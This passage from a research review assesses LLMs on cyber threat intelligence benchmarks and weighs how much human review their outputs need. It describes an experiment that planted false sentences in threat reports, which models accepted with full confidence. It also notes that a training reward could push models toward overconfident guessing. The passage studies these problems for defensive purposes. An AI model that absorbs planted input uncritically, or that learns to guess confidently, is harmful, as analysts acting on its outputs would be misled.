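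The severity percentages look better than they are. Alam and colleagues divide the average error by 7.7, the range of scores in the data, and subtract the result from one. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means that its scores were off by 1.1 points on average. A program that gave every flaw a 7 would score at least 39%.

Models have improved fastest at choosing defenses and recognizing techniques. They have barely improved at identifying root causes. On CTIBench, ChatGPT-4 got 72.0% on this task in 2024, and Sonnet 4.6 got 75.5% two years later. The answer key may account for some of the remaining errors, because several CWE entries can fit one description. In one CTIBench item, a remote user gains access to a SonicWall product with an existing SSH key, a kind of login credential. The official label is CWE-1188, an insecure default setting, but two of the 2024 models chose CWE-798, hard-coded credentials,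 which is also plausible.

The attribution tasks give the most revealing comparison between the two benchmarks. When Berriche and colleagues scored both by the same rule, Sonnet 4.6 got 82% on CTIBench and 42% on AthenaBench, and GPT-5.4 got 70% and 30%. CTIBench's reports had been public for about two years and may well have been in the training data. AthenaBench also condenses each report into bullet points, which could make it harder, so the gap is not purely a measure of memory. Still, a team investigating a new intrusion should not expect accuracy close to 82%.

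Web search raised GPT-5's attribution score from 39% to 63% and its defense score from 32.6% to 51.9%, but its techniques score by only 3.6 points. This fits the idea that attribution suffers most from missing facts. But the bullet points keep malware names and web addresses, and a search for those could lead to the original report, which names the attacker. Alam and colleagues reworded the sources to make this less likely. In their example of a successful defense question, GPT-5 cited the ATT&CK page for the technique, which is where the answer key comes from. An analyst would look there too, but no such page exists for an attack that nobody has written about yet.

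AthenaBench relies on model-written text even more than CTIBench does. GPT-5 drafted the knowledge questions, the attack scenarios and the summaries for attribution, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given GPT-5 a modest advantage. People reviewed a knowledge question only if GPT-5 or Gemini Pro had failed it, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that both models also gave. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), on AI for police responding to cyber incidents, criticizes the scenarios as too technical for first responders. That matters less for analysts, who know the vocabulary. A bigger worry for them is that each scenario describes a single technique in two or three clean sentences, which real reports seldom do.

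### Training small models for the same tasks

In the 2026 project Minerva, Alam, Rastogi and three co-authors trained models for this work. They started with four small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which are cheaper to run than the large commercial ones.

The method is reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a program compares them with the official answer and gives each a reward between 0 and 1. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all eight get a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often with rare identifiers. A model with a 5% chance of success per try will fail all eight tries about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

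When the model gives no fully correct answer to a prompt, the researchers show it the official answer and have it write a short justification. They discard justifications that are poor or reveal that the model was shown the answer, then train the model to produce the rest from the original prompt.

The method raised the four models' average score on 12 tests by 15.8 percentage points, 4.3 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.4% to 68.8% on AthenaBench's root-cause task and from 17.4% to 48.4% on its technique task. Its defense score rose from 6.7% to 42.1%, above the 32.6% that GPT-5 had reached without search. On tasks with standard labels, a small specialized model can close much of the gap with a large general one.

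Some of the gain may not carry over to real reports, because the training and test scenarios for techniques and defenses both derive from ATT&CK. Alam and colleagues also used 900 of the AthenaBench test items to help decide which version of each model to keep, though they kept the training vulnerabilities separate from the test ones by training only on those from before 2025. Attribution was among the training tasks but not among the 12 tests, so the main results don't show whether the method helps with attribution, the hardest part of the job.

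The reward also has a drawback for a team worried about overconfidence, because it could teach a model to guess more often. On a task with a single correct identifier, a wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn nothing, while a lucky guess earns full marks, so the model has no reason to decline to answer.

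## Other researchers' results and the case for human review

Rastogi's group designed the tests behind its own recommendations, so results from elsewhere are a useful check. In 2025 three researchers, not including Rastogi, published an audit of LLMs on full-length threat reports and concluded that the models were inconsistent and overconfident.

### Errors in full-length threat reports

The auditors gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words each. The models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the vulnerabilities and the attack techniques. Without examples in the prompt, they found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of the CVE numbers they listed were wrong. They found only 72% to 77% of the campaigns.

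Two common remedies improved some scores but lowered others. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the F1 scores for vulnerabilities by three to six points but lowered those for group names. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's score on techniques from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered every model's score on campaigns by at least 14 points.

The auditors ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0 to measure inconsistency. The confidence intervals for the scores were at most 0.02 wide for extraction, and 0.06 when the models had to fill in a group's profile from its name and a short description. This variation is small, but a model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change, so the intervals don't show how often an analyst would get a different answer on a second try.

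The evidence of overconfidence is stronger, though it covers only GPT-4o. The auditors took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero would be perfect. Without examples or fine-tuning, the gap ran from 0.13 for techniques to 0.28 for vulnerabilities. It reached 0.91 when a fine-tuned GPT-4o had to name the vulnerabilities a group had exploited. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the model got almost none of these right, so it must have been overconfident.

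Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, repeated the extraction test in October 2026 on nearly the same collection, mainly with two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The models found 81% to 98% of the correct items, but only 6% to 34% of what they listed was correct. GLM listed an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, while the answer key had at most two. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which Qian added as a stronger comparison, was no more precise on vulnerabilities.

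Qian then checked a sample of 360 extracted items for errors. After weighting, 66% were background mentions, which appeared in the report but were unrelated to the incident, such as a flaw from an older attack. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the key, which lists only the main items. The text did not support 1%. Qian describes these percentages as shares of the wrong answers, but the weighted total includes about 13% that matched the key. Without those, background mentions make up about three-quarters of the errors and unsupported items about 1%.

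Hallucination, the fault Rastogi names in public, is therefore almost absent when the model is given the report. A reviewer who only searches the report for each CVE number will miss the error, because the number does appear there. The reviewer has to read the passage to see whether the attackers used that flaw. The exact shares are less certain, because two other LLMs labeled the sample and no person had yet checked the labels. The low precision is also partly due to the strict key.

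### Whether confidence can direct the reviewer

SECURE's confidence test suggested that a model's own confidence estimates are somewhat informative. Qian compared such estimates with how many of five repeated runs produced the same item and how often the report mentioned it. The model's estimates were of little use because over 97% of them fell between 80 and 100. Repetition across runs worked better. Of the group names DeepSeek produced, 32% were correct overall, compared with 50% of the roughly one-third it repeated most often.

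In a simulation, a reviewer who checked only the 20% of vulnerabilities that the model repeated most often would have seen 96% of the correct ones. The same method failed for group names, where 11 of the 13 top-ranked names were wrong. A team would have to test the ranking separately for each kind of item. Qian found that cutoffs set on one collection of reports did not carry over to another.

No signal revealed when a report itself contained a false statement. Qian inserted one sentence into each of 45 reports. When the sentence tied a made-up vulnerability to the incident, the two cheap models accepted the vulnerability in 96% and 100% of cases and were as confident in it as in true items. When the sentence said the vulnerability was unrelated, DeepSeek still linked it to the incident 27% of the time and GLM 4%.

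This is a small-scale measurement of the planted intelligence that the CTIBench paper warned about. A human reviewer would also need a second source to catch it.

### Readiness for daily work

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and a dozen other models on tasks from every stage of an analyst's work. GPT-5 linked 89% of threats to the right attacker but only 65% of cases to the right vulnerability. It scored 39% on AthenaBench's attribution task, so the result depends heavily on how the testers build the questions. GPT-5 was also weak at spotting false flags (F1 score of 0.68), which are clues that attackers plant to implicate someone else.

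Meng and colleagues conclude that substantial reliability gaps remain in operational use, which they attribute more to the material than to the models. Sources contradict each other, old advisories stay in circulation, and new attacks don't resemble past ones. Some of these problems can be fixed. Filtering the retrieved evidence by date and source cut failures caused by outdated evidence from 17.5% to 4.3% in general-purpose models. Another check changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the date or the victim's industry, to see whether the answer changes. This raised GPT-5's false-flag score to 0.77.

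CyberThreat-Eval, which Chen and colleagues built from the workflow of a threat-intelligence team at Microsoft, is the test closest to an analyst's daily work. They tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old models by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. In triage, working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the articles that experts had accepted, but experts had accepted only 36% of the articles it chose. These rates imply that it kept about 273 of 488 articles and missed one of the 99 that experts had accepted. Its precision was poor, but it would still have been a useful filter, removing about 215 articles from the reading pile.

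Results were much worse for labeling attack techniques. GPT-4o found 23% of the ATT&CK techniques in the articles, and 28% of those it listed were right. In one of the team's examples, a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could have led an investigator to pursue harmless code.

The Microsoft analysts use a system that adds web searches, checks against outside databases and expert feedback. Chen and colleagues write that it raised precision on indicators of compromise (traces such as malicious addresses and file fingerprints) by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only two to five points. The system raised o3-mini's precision on techniques from 35% to 42%, but the share of techniques found fell slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't yet run the whole workflow without human oversight.

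### Reviewers who know less than the model

Bhusal and colleagues recommend human review, better-calibrated confidence, and requiring models to explain their answers. But in their own study, most of the models did better than the seven PhD students and seven security professionals with two to ten years' experience who answered 75 of the SECURE questions, which complicates the case for human review.

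| Question set | Human average | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | 77% | 77.9% | 88.6% |
| CWE | 78% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| Vulnerability statements with the record (KCV) | 68% | 64.2% | 87.6% |

The professionals averaged 72% and the students 77%, so work experience did not obviously help. The comparison is rough, because the people answered only a subset of the questions and spent about a minute on each. Still, the gap on KCV is large, and the participants had the vulnerability records to read for those questions.

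ChatGPT-4 judged 87.6% of the KCV statements correctly. Since the only answers are true and false, a reviewer who rejects an answer reverses it. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer can correct about 12 and spoil about 88. Review therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer is at least seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who judged every statement afresh, with 68% accuracy whether the model was right or wrong, would be only about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer and would lower overall accuracy to 68%. A more cautious reviewer, who caught a quarter of the errors and overturned one right answer in a hundred, would raise accuracy by about two percentage points.

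The participants answered questions, though, and didn't check a model's answers, so SECURE doesn't show which kind of reviewer they would have been. Bhusal and colleagues also didn't test whether explanations help people spot mistakes. Asking the models for an explanation raised accuracy on KCV by 2.5% for ChatGPT-4 and 4.4% for Llama3-70B, relative to their earlier scores. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as when ChatGPT-4 supported a false attribution in CTIBench with true facts about the wrong group.

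If the model knows more than the reviewer, the reviewer has to contribute something else. That could be access to the source documents, but this gives no advantage when the model has them too. Access helps when the model has answered from memory or from a bad search result, and when the reviewer can check whether other sources confirm the report.

Knowledge of the organization is a better reason for human review. A company can't learn from the vdec flaw's score of 7.8 whether it owns an affected device, or whether installing the patch would stop a production line. Meng and colleagues found that general-purpose models overlooked local conditions in about 8% of cases, and specialized models in 14%. Giving the model the company's equipment lists can help, but some of what staff know is not in any file.

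Human review is also a matter of responsibility, because someone has to answer for shutting down a plant or publicly accusing a government, however accurate the model is. This argument supports having a person make the decision, which is different from having a person check every label that went into it. A reviewer who signs off on hundreds of answers a day without time to read them can't take real responsibility for them.

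Using the model may also change the reviewer's own judgment. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with security backgrounds, 11 working unaided and 10 free to use any LLM. The group with LLM access did better on most tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly judged a legitimate message that looked like phishing, against 18% of the unaided students. But the group with LLM access did worse on some harder questions about matching defenses to threats, and missed a few practical ideas that the unaided students had, such as fingerprint login.

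Pekaric and colleagues conclude that LLMs help psychologically resilient people most, while less resilient people risk relying on them too much. In the group with LLMs, the correlation between resilience and accuracy was 0.86, but the group had only ten people, and their resilience scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 on a scale from 6 to 30. On hard tasks the correlation was only 0.26, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not measure how often anyone accepted wrong advice, so over-reliance is their interpretation. Some students even ignored the LLM on difficult tasks where it would probably have helped.

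### The case for relying on models more

The best argument for less review is that the alternative is often no analysis. Meng and colleagues count more than 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 130 a day, and put average growth at 25% a year. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 22 hours a day. Chen's colleagues at Microsoft said analyzing a single incident usually takes several hours. A flaw can also become urgent as soon as a working attack appears, so a correct answer that waits for approval may arrive too late.

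Human experts are also a weaker safeguard than their titles suggest. RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes a multiple-choice quiz at a 2025 security conference, where 279 attendees played against 39 models. The attendees got nearly 33% of their answers wrong, and only three models, all small or old, did worse. Experts miss things in real work too. One of the Microsoft reviewers had read several articles about an attack on MikroTik routers but didn't notice, until the system pointed it out, that many of the devices shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password.

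These points justify using models widely, but they don't remove the need for review. The conference players were volunteers, and RSAC reports that the models' accuracy dropped substantially when the same questions had no answer options. No company runs all the products affected by the 48,000 vulnerabilities. More importantly, most of a model's daily outputs lead to no immediate action, so far fewer decisions need a person than there are outputs.

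### Which outputs a person should check

A team could check every output before acting on it, only those with serious consequences, or only those where the model's confidence seems low. Rastogi's remark that there should "always" be a human in the loop best fits checking every output. SECURE's emphasis on high-stakes settings gives some support to checking only outputs with serious consequences. Neither supports letting high-confidence answers through unchecked.

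The evidence supports them on that point. Qian's rankings are useful for deciding what to read first, but the planted sentences show that a confident answer can be entirely false. Disagreement between models has a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues used it to sort their own failure cases. Four LLMs labeled each case twice, and people reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed or a model gave two different labels, under 1.8% of the total. The resulting mix of categories came close to that of human annotators. But similar totals can hide wrong labels on individual cases, and no one would have reviewed a case that all four models mislabeled in the same way both times.

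It is safer for a team to choose which outputs to review by their consequences, provided that it doesn't rely on the model's own severity ratings. If the team checks only flaws that the model rates "critical", no one will check a critical flaw that the model underrates. It would be better to base the rule on the action that would follow from the output. A person would have to approve blocking a supplier's network, naming a culprit or postponing a patch on an exposed server, but not sorting the morning's articles. The team could then check a random sample of the unreviewed outputs to estimate how many errors the rule misses.
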